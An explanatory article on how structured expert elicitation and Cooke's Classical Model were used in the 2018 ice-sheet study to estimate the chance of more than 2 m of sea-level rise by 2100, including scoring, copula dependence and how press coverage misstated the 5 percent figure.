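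Measurements over the next few decades could be more informative. If the rate of sea-level rise is doubling every 18 years, which would lead to 2 m by 2100, it will be about 8 mm a year in 2040, compared with 5.8 mm a year if the present acceleration continues. Satellites would easily detect the difference. They would give less warning if Antarctic ice loss jumped only after about 2060, as it does in some of DeConto and colleagues' simulations at 3 °C of warming.

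## How structured expert elicitation turns judgments into probabilities

Coastal planners need a probability for a rise of more than 2 m, but models and measurements alone have not produced one. The people best placed to judge it are specialists who know both, including their weaknesses. Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting their judgments as probabilities, testing how well they state uncertainty, and combining the results.

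Structured expert elicitation suits only some questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, note that expert opinion is unnecessary for something a laboratory can measure, such as the speed of light, and pointless in a field with no relevant measurements. Good subjects can be measured in principle but not in practice, like the toxicity of a new substance in humans. Ice loss by 2100 is similar, because the measurement will come too late for anyone deciding on a sea wall now. The experts' answers contain no new evidence about ice, and Bamber and colleagues describe elicitation as a complement to research on how ice sheets behave, not a substitute for it.

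A structured expert elicitation asks each specialist for a range of possible values as well as a best guess. An ordinary poll would ask only for the best guess and count every answer equally. That measures how much the specialists disagree, which can be very different from how uncertain they are. If twenty glaciologists all guessed 60 cm, but each thought that anything from 10 to 200 cm was possible, a poll would show perfect agreement and miss their uncertainty.

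In the 2018 exercise, the glaciologists discussed the questions as a group to clear up misunderstandings, but each answered privately. They saw preliminary combined results on the second day and could revise their answers, though few did. The exercise also differed in this way from the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's answers over several rounds and ideally move towards a consensus.

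### Seed questions and target questions

The 2018 exercise used the Classical Model, a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. Cooke also helped run the exercise. The name refers to classical hypothesis testing, because the method treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis to compare with data.

Experts answer each question with their 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentiles. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

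Target questions cover the quantities of interest, such as discharge from West Antarctica by 2100. Seed questions test the experts on values that the organisers already know, or will soon learn, but the experts do not know. In an earlier ice-sheet elicitation, for example, experts estimated the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009–2010, in kilograms per square metre. Few glaciologists would know that number, but a good one should be able to give a sensible range.

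Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, say the best seed questions are predictions about the targets' subject that can be checked shortly after the elicitation. These are rarely available, so organisers often use unpublished or obscure past data, or questions from a neighbouring subject. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for most studies, and the 2018 exercise had 16. The method assumes that people who state their uncertainty well on the seed questions will also do so on the targets. This is a big assumption when the seed questions concern recent measurements and the targets concern the possible collapse of an ice sheet.

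### Scoring statistical accuracy

It is hard to judge an expert by a single answer, because one true value in ten should fall outside a correct 90 percent range. The more ranges miss the true value, the harder it is to attribute the misses to chance. In Colson and Cooke's example, an expert answers ten questions. If the expert's probabilities are right, there is a 7 percent chance that three or more true values fall outside the ranges, a 1 percent chance that four or more do, and a 0.2 percent chance that five or more do.

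The Classical Model's score for statistical accuracy extends this idea to all three percentiles. They divide the possible values into four bins: below the 5th percentile, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. If the expert is right about the probabilities, the true values should fall into these bins with frequencies close to

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analysts count how many true values fall into each bin and divide by n, the number of seed questions, to get the observed frequencies s. They measure the mismatch between s and p with a quantity called relative information:

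I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where the sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin contributes zero. It equals zero if s and p are identical and grows as they diverge. The test statistic is T = 2n × I(s, p). If the expert's probabilities are right and the seed questions are independent of one another, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. (There are three and not four because the frequencies have to add up to 1.) The accuracy score is the probability that a chi-square variable of this kind exceeds T. In other words, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

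Suppose that expert A answers 16 seed questions and the true values fall into the four bins 1, 7, 7 and 1 times. Then

I = 2 × [0.0625 × ln(0.0625/0.05) + 0.4375 × ln(0.4375/0.45)] = 0.0032

so T is 32 × 0.0032, or about 0.10, and the score is 0.99. For expert B the counts are 4, 4, 4 and 4. Half of the true values lie outside B's 90 percent ranges, so B is badly overconfident. I is now 0.51, T is 16.3, and the score is about 0.001. The table adds two other invented experts.

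| Expert | True values in each bin | T | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, well calibrated | 1, 7, 7, 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| B, ranges too narrow | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16.3 | 0.001 |
| C, ranges too wide | 0, 8, 8, 0 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| D, medians too low | 0, 2, 13, 1 | 10.7 | 0.014 |

Expert C's ranges contain every true value, which lowers C's score, but much less than overconfidence lowers B's. Expert D's ranges contain 15 of the 16 true values, but D still scores poorly because 14 of them are above D's median.

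Small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical 90 percent ranges for ten questions and differ in only four medians. One expert's four medians happen to equal the true values, which puts those values in the second bin and lowers that expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39. Both experts are well calibrated, yet the method would give one about twice the weight of the other. The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with as few as ten questions.

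The assumption that seed questions are independent may be a bigger problem. If several of them concern snowfall in the same unusual year, one surprise can push many true values into the same bin, and a well-calibrated expert will score poorly. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related questions. In the worst case, 68 percent of them scored below 0.05, when only 5 percent should have.

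Calleo corrects for this by estimating how many independent questions would carry as much information as the seeds. If 16 related questions are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, the simplest correction divides T by 1.5. Expert B's score would then rise from 0.001 to 0.012, enough to pass a cutoff of 0.01. When Calleo applied the same divisor to 45 past studies, the share of experts who scored below 0.05 fell from 75 to 61 percent. Adding more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. If every pair of seeds had a correlation of at least 0.25, they could never carry more information than about 15 independent questions, however many were added.

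### From three percentiles to a distribution

Three percentiles do not show how the probability is spread between or beyond them. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues explain in the supplement to *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* that a bell curve often cannot fit all three because it has only two adjustable numbers. They instead used the distribution that adds as little information as possible to what the expert said.

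For each question, the analysts find the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and, for a seed question, the true value. They extend it at each end by 10 percent of its length. They then spread each expert's probability over the extended interval, with 5 percent between the bottom and the expert's 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th percentile and the median, 45 percent between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5 percent between the 95th percentile and the top. Within each of these ranges, the probability is spread evenly.

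Suppose an expert gives 5, 20 and 90 cm, and the whole panel's answers run from 0 to 200 cm. The interval is then −20 to 220 cm. The distribution puts 3 percent of the probability in each centimetre between 5 and 20 cm, but only about 0.04 percent in each centimetre above 90 cm.

Above the 95th percentile, the shape of an expert's distribution depends on this convention and on the other experts' answers. In the example, the expert's distribution gives a 2.5 percent chance of more than 155 cm. If a colleague's answer raised the top of the panel's range from 200 to 300 cm, that chance would rise to 3.6 percent, even though the expert's own answers stayed the same. Even colleagues with zero weight can have this effect. Probabilities well below 5 percent are therefore less trustworthy than the percentiles the experts stated.

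### Informativeness and weights

Accuracy alone would favour cautious experts with wide ranges. An expert who gives a range of 3 to 90 percent for some proportion may be right every time and still be of little use. The Classical Model therefore also scores informativeness, which measures how much an expert's distribution differs from an even spread over the whole interval:

informativeness = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

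Here rₖ is the share of the interval's length in bin k. The score is averaged over the questions and is zero for an expert whose percentiles match an even spread.

The score measures how concentrated an expert's probability is, which is only loosely related to the width of the range. Hanea and Nane give examples for an interval from 0 to 100. An expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one with a range half as wide, at 40, 50 and 60, scores 1.14. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, although that range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, because the expert puts 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17.

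The analysts multiply each expert's accuracy score by their informativeness score and weight the experts in proportion to the results. Anyone whose accuracy score is below a chosen cutoff gets no weight. Suppose that experts A, B, C and D have informativeness scores of 1.0, 1.8, 0.6 and 1.2, and that only B's accuracy score is below a cutoff of 0.01. The products for the other three are 0.99 for A, 0.20 for C and 0.016 for D, so A gets 82 percent of the weight, C 17 percent and D 1 percent.

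Accuracy largely determines the product because it varies much more than informativeness. In 2018, the accuracy scores spanned seven orders of magnitude, while informativeness varied by about a factor of three. B's very narrow ranges therefore couldn't have made up for missing half of the true values, even without a cutoff.

### Why a cutoff encourages honest answers

Experts who want more influence might state narrower ranges than they believe, since this raises their informativeness. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if people get their best expected score only by stating their true beliefs. The Classical Model's scoring rule is strictly proper in the long run if the cutoff is above zero.

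If an expert makes every range narrower than they believe it should be, adding seed questions leaves the gain in informativeness about the same. The mismatch between s and p also persists, so T grows with the number of questions, and the accuracy score eventually falls below any cutoff, leaving the expert with no weight. An honest, well-calibrated expert's accuracy score does not decline this way. It is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so a cutoff of 0.01 excludes such an expert only about once in 100 times.

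With only 16 questions, an expert might be able to give answers that differ slightly from what they believe without being penalized. Critics have also objected that the method's accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule by itself.

The theory doesn't specify the cutoff, so analysts often choose it by trial. They begin with all the experts, drop the one with the lowest accuracy, recompute the combined distribution, and repeat. At each step they score the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and they keep the version with the highest score. This can leave only one or two experts with any weight. Bamber and colleagues instead used a fixed cutoff of 0.01, so that several experts from both their workshops would have weight.

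### Averaging probabilities instead of percentiles

The analysts combine the experts' judgments by taking a weighted average of their probability densities, which show how each expert spreads probability across the possible values. Averaging the percentiles instead gives a very different answer when the experts disagree.

Two experts with equal weight might estimate a percentage, with one giving 5, 15 and 25 and the other giving 40, 50 and 60. Averaging the percentiles gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5. This combined distribution puts about two-thirds of its probability between 25 and 40, where both experts think the true value is very unlikely to be. Averaging the densities puts only 1.4 percent there. The resulting distribution has two peaks, one for each expert, and a 90 percent range from about 6 to 60. The wide range is appropriate because the analysts don't know which expert is right.

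Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, show what goes wrong. If f and g are the two experts' densities at any given percentile, and h is the density that results from averaging the percentiles, then

1/h = ½ × (1/f + 1/g)

Averaging two experts' percentiles makes the combined density the harmonic mean of their densities, which stays close to the smaller of the two. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, while their ordinary average is 0.5. One expert's low density can therefore bring the combined density close to zero even when the other's is high. In 18 of 33 past panels, distributions made by averaging percentiles scored below 0.05 for accuracy on the seed questions.

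How the experts' answers are combined can affect the estimated chance of an extreme rise as much as the answers themselves. If one credible expert in five thinks a collapse is likely and the others consider it nearly impossible, averaging their probability densities preserves a substantial chance of collapse, while averaging their percentiles can hide it.

### Central and tail dependence

In 2018 the experts gave separate percentiles for accumulation, runoff and discharge on each ice sheet. The probability of a given total also depends on how these quantities vary together. The probability that three quantities all exceed their 95th percentiles is 0.000125 (1 in 8,000) if they are independent, but 0.05, or 400 times as high, if they are fully dependent, meaning that one is extreme exactly when the others are.

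Dependence also changes the percentiles of the total. Suppose that each of three contributions follows a bell curve whose 95th percentile is 10 cm above its mean. If they are independent, the 95th percentile of their sum is 17 cm above its mean (10 × √3). If they are fully dependent, it is 30 cm above. Even weak dependence can have a large effect when there are many quantities. A briefing note for the 2018 experts gave the example of 500 quantities with a correlation of only 0.2 between each pair. Ignoring the correlation would make the range for their sum ten times too narrow.

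Correlation describes how two quantities vary together on average, but they may be related differently at the extremes. The same briefing note gave the example of two Greenland glaciers, Jakobshavn and Petermann, which are more than 1,200 km apart. In ordinary conditions, local weather may control each glacier's losses, so the losses may have little connection. But a huge loss at Jakobshavn would suggest widespread warming, which would probably affect Petermann too. Tail dependence is the tendency of two quantities to take extreme values together, and central dependence is the link between their more ordinary values.

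Most glaciologists are not used to estimating central or tail dependence, so the organisers asked them for conditional probabilities. For central dependence, they asked how likely one quantity is to exceed its median if another has exceeded its own. The answer is 50 percent if the two are independent. For tail dependence, they asked the same question about the 95th percentiles, and the answer under independence is 5 percent.

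Some experts answered in numbers and others in words. In *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) reanalysed the answers and converted them all to a common scale. The table shows part of that scale.

| Description of the link | Chance of exceeding the median if the other quantity does | Chance of exceeding the 95th percentile if the other quantity does |
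|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | 80% | 80% |
| Positive | 70% | 50% |
| Weak positive | 60% | 30% |
| Independent | 50% | 5% |
| Weak negative | 40% | 3% |

The scale is coarse in its last column, which matters most for extreme totals. It has no step between 5 and 30 percent, so an expert can't use it to express a slight tail dependence of, say, 10 percent.

### Joining the distributions with copulas

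The analysts then need a joint distribution that agrees with each expert's percentiles and with the answers about dependence. They build it with copulas, functions that join separate distributions into a joint one. A copula C(u, v) gives the probability that one quantity is below its percentile u and the other is below its percentile v, with both percentiles written as fractions. Because it uses only these ranks, it works with distributions of any shape. The chance that one quantity exceeds its percentile p if the other has done so is

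(1 − 2p + C(p, p)) / (1 − p)

If the quantities are independent, C(p, p) is p² and the formula gives 1 − p, which is 5 percent at the 95th percentile. If they are fully dependent, C(p, p) is p and the formula gives 100 percent.

Two copulas can be similar for ordinary values but differ at the extremes. Kurowicka and colleagues list a Gaussian copula, the kind implied by joint bell curves, and a Gumbel copula. With either one, if one quantity exceeds its median, the other has a 70 percent chance of exceeding its own. If one quantity exceeds its 95th percentile, the chance that the other does too is 31 percent with the Gaussian and 50 percent with the Gumbel. The chance that both exceed their 95th percentiles is therefore about 1.6 percent with the Gaussian and 2.5 percent with the Gumbel, compared with 0.25 percent if the quantities are independent.

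As the threshold rises, the Gaussian copula's figure falls towards zero, while this Gumbel copula's stays close to 48 percent. Statisticians call the Gaussian copula "tail independent" because of this fall, although it still implies a considerable link at the 95th percentile. After a pilot study, Bamber and colleagues expected tail dependence to be important, so they did not rely on Gaussian copulas alone.

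Nine quantities form 36 pairs, too many to ask about. The organisers chose the pairs they thought most important, and between ice sheets they asked only about discharge. They assumed the remaining pairs had no links beyond those the chosen pairs implied. They asked about dependence only for 5 °C of warming in 2100 and used the same answers for every other date and for 2 °C of warming.

An expert's answers about different pairs of variables may be incompatible. One expert's answers implied a 70 percent chance that Greenland's runoff would exceed its 95th percentile if its discharge exceeded its own. Given that expert's other answers, Kurowicka and colleagues could get no closer than 47 percent with standard copulas.

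A computer draws values for accumulation, runoff and discharge from each expert's joint distribution. For each of the three ice sheets, it adds discharge and runoff and subtracts accumulation, then sums the three results. Tens of thousands of draws produce that expert's distribution for the total contribution to sea level. The analysts average across experts only after this step, so each total reflects one person's view of how the ice sheets behave together.

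## The 2018 elicitation and the probability of more than 2 metres

In early 2018, Bamber and colleagues used this procedure to question 22 ice-sheet experts. The published results imply about a 10 percent chance of more than 2 m of sea-level rise by 2100 if the world warms by 5 °C, and less than a 1 percent chance if it warms by 2 °C.

### The experts and their questions

Thirteen of the experts worked in North America and met in Washington on 25 and 26 January. The other nine worked in Europe and met near London on 20 and 21 February. Bamber and colleagues chose active researchers based on their recent publications and participation in the field's joint projects. They also tried to balance age, gender and specialism, and to avoid choosing several people from one research group. They invited nine others, but four could not attend and five did not wish to.

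Some of the experts had produced the models and theory they were asked to judge. Robert DeConto was on the panel, as were Christian Schoof, who derived the formula for flow across a grounding line, and Helene Seroussi, who was first author on the ISMIP6 results for Antarctica. The elicitation therefore shows how far people who knew the models well trusted the results, and it is not independent of those models.

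Each expert answered the 16 seed questions and then the target questions on accumulation, runoff and discharge in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. The target questions covered 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 in both the 2 °C and the 5 °C world, with warming levelling off in 2100. East Antarctic runoff was taken as zero, which left eight quantities, or 64 across all the dates and temperatures, and the experts had to give three percentiles for each. They had no time limit and took about six to eight hours.

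The experts all started from the same reference figures for 2000–2010. In these figures, Greenland received 700 gigatonnes of snow a year and lost 400 as runoff and 500 as discharge, a net loss of 200. West Antarctica, including the Antarctic Peninsula, received 940 and discharged 1,015. East Antarctica was in balance, gaining and losing 1,130.

Two of the 22 experts still misunderstood the definitions. One in the European group interpreted the three processes differently from the questionnaire, and one in the American group misread the baseline values. Bamber and colleagues removed both experts' answers, so the results draw on the other 20.

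During the second workshop, the organisers also noticed that "discharge" was ambiguous. Four of the 22 experts had given the total discharge instead of the part that raises sea level, which is smaller where the ice rests on ground below sea level. One of the four had a large weight, so the analysts converted that expert's Antarctic figures using ratios from an ice-sheet model.

Eight of the 20 experts scored above the cutoff of 0.01 for statistical accuracy and received weight:

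| Expert | Accuracy score | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 1.68 | 9% |
| 27 | 0.09 | 1.51 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 7% |
| 24 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 3% |

Six of the eight experts came from the Washington workshop. The two from the London workshop, experts 24 and 27, together have 12 percent of the weight. Expert 14 has more weight than expert 3 despite a lower accuracy score, because expert 14's ranges on the seed questions were more informative.

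### Ice loss by 2100

The table gives the ice sheets' contributions to sea level between 2000 and 2100 in centimetres, as medians with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Ice sheet | 2 °C | 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 13 (2–57) | 23 (2–99) |
| West Antarctica | 8 (−3–44) | 18 (−5–93) |
| East Antarctica | 0 (−8–12) | 2 (−11–46) |
| All three | 26 (3–81) | 51 (7–178) |

These figures include the baseline contribution of 7.6 cm, which the analysts added after the workshops. The experts' answers alone give medians of 18 and 43 cm for the total, and 95th percentiles of 73 and 170 cm.

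The distribution for 5 °C is lopsided. Its 95th percentile is 127 cm above the median, while its 5th percentile is 44 cm below. Bamber and colleagues think this reflects a shared belief that strong warming could trigger large instabilities.

Each ice sheet's share of the sea-level rise also changes as the total grows. The next table shows the average contribution of each ice sheet in centimetres with 5 °C of warming, both over all outcomes and over the highest ones.

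| Ice sheet | All outcomes | Top half | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 33 | 49 | 60 |
| West Antarctica | 27 | 44 | 95 |
| East Antarctica | 6 | 13 | 39 |
| All three | 67 | 106 | 194 |

Greenland supplies about half of the total on average. In the top tenth of outcomes, it supplies only about 30 percent, while West Antarctica supplies half and East Antarctica a fifth. Greenland's contribution in those outcomes is less than twice its average, whereas West Antarctica's is three and a half times its average and East Antarctica's more than six times. Most of the extra ice in those outcomes therefore comes from Antarctica, where retreat could sustain itself.

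Greenland still affects the chance of 2 m, because the more it adds, the less Antarctica has to. With the IPCC's median projections for everything else under very high emissions, Antarctica would have to add 1.36 m. If Greenland added 0.6 m, as in the experts' top tenth, and the ocean's expansion, glaciers and water stored on land together added another 0.6 m, Antarctica would have to add 0.8 m.

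The two workshops reached similar average totals but divided them differently among the ice sheets. Bamber and colleagues calculated each group's result separately, using the cutoff that worked best on the seed questions. Without the 7.6 cm baseline, the average ice loss for 5 °C was 60 cm in the American group and 65 cm in the European group, with 95th percentiles of 157 and 198 cm. But the American group expected 33 cm from Greenland and 23 cm from West Antarctica, while the European group expected 20 and 35 cm, so the similarity of their average totals is partly a coincidence.

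An earlier elicitation in 2012 assumed 3.5 °C of warming and found a median of 29 cm and a 95th percentile of 84 cm for 2010–2100. Averaging the 2018 results for 2 and 5 °C, without the baseline, gives a median of about 30 cm and a 95th percentile of about 120 cm. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that the experts' median hardly changed while their 95th percentile rose by almost half.

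Bamber and colleagues attribute the change to research on new feedbacks, including cliff collapse, and to growing ice loss. DeConto and Pollard had published their simulations of cliff collapse two years before the workshops, and the much lower revision came out three years after the workshops. The experts' Antarctic estimates fall between the results that Edwards and colleagues' emulator gives with and without cliff failure, and their medians are closer to the results without it, so the experts did not simply adopt the 2016 results.

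### Adding the other sources

The experts estimated only the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise. To get the total rise, Bamber and colleagues took the sea-level projections that Kopp and others had published in 2014 and replaced the ice-sheet values with random draws from the experts' combined distribution. They kept the original projections for the other sources. Those for thermal expansion and glaciers came from climate models, and those for water stored on land came from past relationships between population, dam building and groundwater pumping.

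For the hotter world, they used projections of the other components under RCP8.5. Unlike the experts' estimates, these projections include uncertainty about warming. For the cooler world, they used projections that Rasmussen and others had made for 2 °C.

The results, in centimetres above the level in 2000, are:

| Date and warming by 2100 | Median | 17th–83rd percentiles | 5th–95th | 1st–99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
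| 2050, 2 °C | 30 | 22–40 | 16–49 | 10–61 |
| 2050, 5 °C | 34 | 26–47 | 21–61 | 16–77 |
| 2100, 2 °C | 69 | 49–98 | 36–126 | 21–163 |
| 2100, 5 °C | 111 | 79–174 | 62–238 | 43–329 |

For 5 °C, sources other than the ice sheets raise both the median and the 95th percentile by 60 cm. For 2 °C, they raise the median by 43 cm and the 95th percentile by 45 cm. These sources have much narrower ranges than the ice sheets, so they shift the distribution upwards without widening it much.

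The experts' median for 5 °C is 30 cm above the IPCC's medium-confidence median for the same warming, and their 83rd percentile is 69 cm above the IPCC's. Most of this gap comes from the ice sheets, and only a little from the choice of projections for the other sources. The IPCC's 2021 medians for thermal expansion, glaciers and water stored on land under very high emissions sum to 51 cm, which is 9 cm less than the amount added to the experts' ice-sheet estimates for those sources.

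### Where the 5 percent came from

The 2019 paper doesn't give a probability of exceeding 2 m. According to its abstract, the estimated total "exceeds 2 m at the 95th percentile". That percentile is 2.38 m, so the statement is correct, but it is easy to misread as a 5 percent chance of exceeding 2 m.

The scientists' own publicity contains this misreading. *New projections of future sea-level rise based on expert judgement*, the plain-language summary from GlobalMass, the research project behind the study, describes "a small but meaningful (5%) probability" of a rise above two metres in the hotter world. The University of Bristol's press release, *Expert judgement provides better understanding of the effect of melting ice sheets* (2019), quotes Bamber in almost the same words, but without a percentage. In an article republished as the Cabot Institute's *Climate change*, Bamber and Oppenheimer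 wrote that there was a 5 percent chance that the rise could exceed two metres with 5 °C of warming.

News reports spread the number. McGrath (2019), in *Climate change*, a BBC report, gave the range as 62 to 238 cm and the chance of reaching its high end as around 5 percent, which is right for 238 cm. McGrath also quoted Bamber comparing the risk to a one-in-20 chance of being run over when crossing the road. Bamber's department at Bristol repeated the comparison in a tweet, which EcoWatch's *Worst Case Sea Level Rise by Century’s End Could Be Doubled* reproduced. The tweet gave 5 percent as the chance of more than 2 m by 2100, instead of 238 cm, and did not mention 5 °C.

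Rutgers University (2019), where Kopp worked, correctly reported about a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding 7.8 feet (2.38 m) if emissions grew unchecked. In Inside Climate News' *Coasts Should Plan for 6.5 Feet Sea Level Rise by 2100*, Oppenheimer remarks that nobody would board a plane with "a one-third or even 10 percent chance" of crashing. He was making an analogy about risk, so the remark is not a source for the 10 percent estimate.

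The popular version thus gives only about half the estimated chance of more than 2 m in a world that warms by 5 °C. When it leaves out the temperature, it also greatly overstates the overall chance, because the probability of 5 °C by 2100 is perhaps 1 or 2 percent on present evidence. The omission seemed harmless in 2019 because the scientists described 5 °C as roughly "business as usual".

### Reading the chance of 2 metres from the percentiles

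The published percentiles are enough for an estimate. For 5 °C, the chance of exceeding 174 cm is 17 percent and the chance of exceeding 238 cm is 5 percent. The distance from 174 to 200 cm is 41 percent of the distance from 174 to 238 cm:

(200 − 174) / (238 − 174) = 0.41

If the chance falls along a straight line between the two points, the chance of exceeding 2 m is

17% − 0.41 × (17% − 5%) = 12%

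A straight line is probably too generous, because higher values usually become progressively rarer. If the chance instead falls by the same proportion with every extra centimetre, the result is

17% × (5/17)^0.41 = 10%

The higher percentiles support the second method, because the chance of exceeding a given rise falls at a nearly constant proportional rate. It falls by about 1.9 percent of its value with each centimetre from 174 to 238 cm, and by about 1.8 percent from 238 cm to the 99th percentile at 329 cm.

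The ice-sheet results also imply about a 10 percent chance of more than 2 m. The other sources add about 60 cm, so the ice sheets would have to contribute about 140 cm for the total to reach 2 m, and the 90th percentile of their combined contribution is 141 cm. If the other sources added only 51 cm, as in the IPCC's later projections, the chance would fall to about 9 percent.

Bamber and colleagues reached the same figure in 2022, when they published curves showing how each percentile rises over time. In the 5 °C world, they put the chance of more than 2 m at about 10 percent by 2100 and 30 percent by 2150. They also give a 50 percent chance of more than 1 m by 2100. This seems slightly low, because their 2019 results have a median of 1.11 m, and interpolating those results gives a chance of about 60 percent.

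For 2 °C of warming, the 99th percentile is 1.63 m, so the chance of more than 2 m is below 1 percent. The chance of exceeding a given rise falls from 5 to 1 percent over the 37 cm between the 95th and 99th percentiles. If it fell fivefold again over the next 37 cm, which ends at 2 m, it would be 0.2 percent. This figure is only an extrapolation, and the shape of the distribution so far above the median depends heavily on the analysts' conventions. Still, on the experts' estimates, a rise of more than 2 m is at least ten times as likely with 5 °C of warming as with 2 °C.

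### Which processes drive the uncertainty

In 2022 Bamber and colleagues went back to the separate answers on accumulation, runoff and discharge. Kurowicka and colleagues later published the full set for 5 °C in 2100. The table gives these answers in centimetres of sea level, without the baseline. The last column shows how strongly each process correlates with the total ice-sheet contribution.

| Process | Median | 5th–95th percentiles | Correlation with total |
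|---|---|---|---|
| West Antarctic discharge | 14 | 0–91 | 0.83 |
| Greenland runoff | 11 | 0–74 | 0.50 |
| Greenland discharge | 6 | 0–29 | 0.48 |
| East Antarctic discharge | 4 | −2–51 | 0.75 |
| East Antarctic accumulation | 3 | −3–16 | 0.10 |
| West Antarctic accumulation | 2 | −17–12 | 0.03 |
| Greenland accumulation | 2 | −4–14 | 0.10 |
| West Antarctic runoff | 1 | 0–9 | 0.24 |

Positive numbers for accumulation mean more snow, which lowers sea level. West Antarctic discharge and Greenland runoff have the widest ranges, and Bamber and colleagues found the same for 2 °C of warming.

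The wide range for Greenland's runoff surprised the researchers, because glaciologists understand surface melting better than the flow of ice into the sea. They traced it to processes that models represent poorly. Runoff depends strongly on albedo, the share of sunlight that the surface reflects, which depends on dust, algae, fresh snow and rain. Runoff also depends on clouds, which climate models simulate differently. In one comparison, models of Greenland's surface differed by a factor of three in both the amount of runoff and its trend, although all used the same climate data for 1980–2012.

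Bamber and colleagues also suspect that the ice-sheet models respond too weakly to warming. The ISMIP6 simulations project that Greenland will contribute 9 ± 5 cm by 2100 under RCP8.5, with the air over the island 9 to 10 °C warmer than before industrialisation. The ice sheet would add 8 cm in a century even at its average 2010–2019 rate of loss. The experts' 17th–83rd percentile range for Greenland at 5 °C is 10 to 60 cm, compared with 9 to 18 cm in the IPCC's projections for very high emissions. Greenland therefore accounts for a good part of the gap between the experts and the models, although most of the debate about a 2 m rise has been about Antarctica.

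The experts also ranked the causes behind each process, though not all of them answered every question, and a ranking doesn't show how much more one cause matters than another. For discharge from both East and West Antarctica, they ranked buttressing by ice shelves first. They expected ice-cliff collapse to become more important in West Antarctica by 2300. For melting under the Antarctic ice shelves, they thought warm deep water flowing onto the continental shelf mattered far more than changes in the Atlantic's overturning circulation. In Greenland, which has few ice shelves, they ranked friction at the glacier bed first for discharge and albedo first for the surface.

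The 22 experts disagreed about why West Antarctica is losing ice. Seven attributed the recent trend mainly to natural variability, seven mainly to external causes such as warming, and eight gave the two equal weight. For Greenland, 18 of the 22 attributed the trend largely or entirely to external causes. The disagreement about West Antarctica affects projections because modellers tune ice-sheet models to recent observations. If part of West Antarctica's loss is a natural fluctuation, a model that treats all of it as a response to warming will exaggerate future losses.

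To measure how much each ice sheet contributes to the uncertainty in the total, Bamber and colleagues calculated the ratio

Var(E[total | ice sheet]) / Var(total)

Suppose someone could learn in advance exactly how much ice West Antarctica will lose by 2100. The expected total would then rise or fall depending on what they learned. The ratio is the variance of these changes divided by the variance of the total. It is 0 if knowing the ice loss would not change the expected total, and 1 if the ice loss determines the total.

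| Ice sheet, 2100 | 2 °C | 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| West Antarctica | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Greenland | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| East Antarctica | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Sum | 1.26 | 1.49 |

The three ratios would sum to 1 if the ice sheets behaved independently. They sum to more because the experts expected large losses to occur together, so knowing one ice sheet's loss also helps predict the others. The higher sum for 5 °C shows a stronger connection in the hotter world. By 2300, East Antarctica's ratio in that world reaches 0.75, the highest of the three.

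In the central estimates, East Antarctica contributes only 2 cm by 2100, which supports Bamber and colleagues' conclusion that it plays no significant role until the 22nd century. That conclusion is less true of the chance of more than 2 m. At 5 °C, East Antarctica's ratio for 2100 is already higher than Greenland's, and it adds an average of 39 cm in the top tenth of outcomes. It matters partly because the experts thought conditions severe enough to destabilise it would usually cause large losses in West Antarctica too.

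In the 5 °C scenario, the 95th percentile for East Antarctica rises from 46 cm in 2100 to almost 4 m in 2200, when the 95th percentile for all the ice sheets reaches 7.5 m. The median for all the ice sheets in 2200 is only 1.3 m, so for that year the experts were even less sure about the extremes than about the middle.

### The 2024 reanalysis of dependence

Kurowicka and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2019 study, rebuilt the joint distributions of the eight weighted experts with a wider choice of copulas. They considered only the ice sheets, for 5 °C in 2100 and without the baseline. The results, in centimetres, show how much the weights and the links between processes matter:

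| Method | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, processes independent | 62 | 46 | 173 |
| Performance weights, processes independent | 59 | 48 | 148 |
| Performance weights, with dependence | 59 | 44 | 165 |

Dependence spreads out the outcomes but leaves the mean almost unchanged, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, however the parts vary together. The 95th percentile rises by 17 cm, or 11 percent, while the median falls by 5 cm. Bamber and colleagues reported an effect of roughly 15 percent in 2019.

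The new 95th percentile is only 5 cm below the original analysis's 170 cm, so the more elaborate method largely confirms the earlier result. Lowering the upper end of the total by 5 cm would reduce the chance of more than 2 m from about 10 percent to just over 9 percent.

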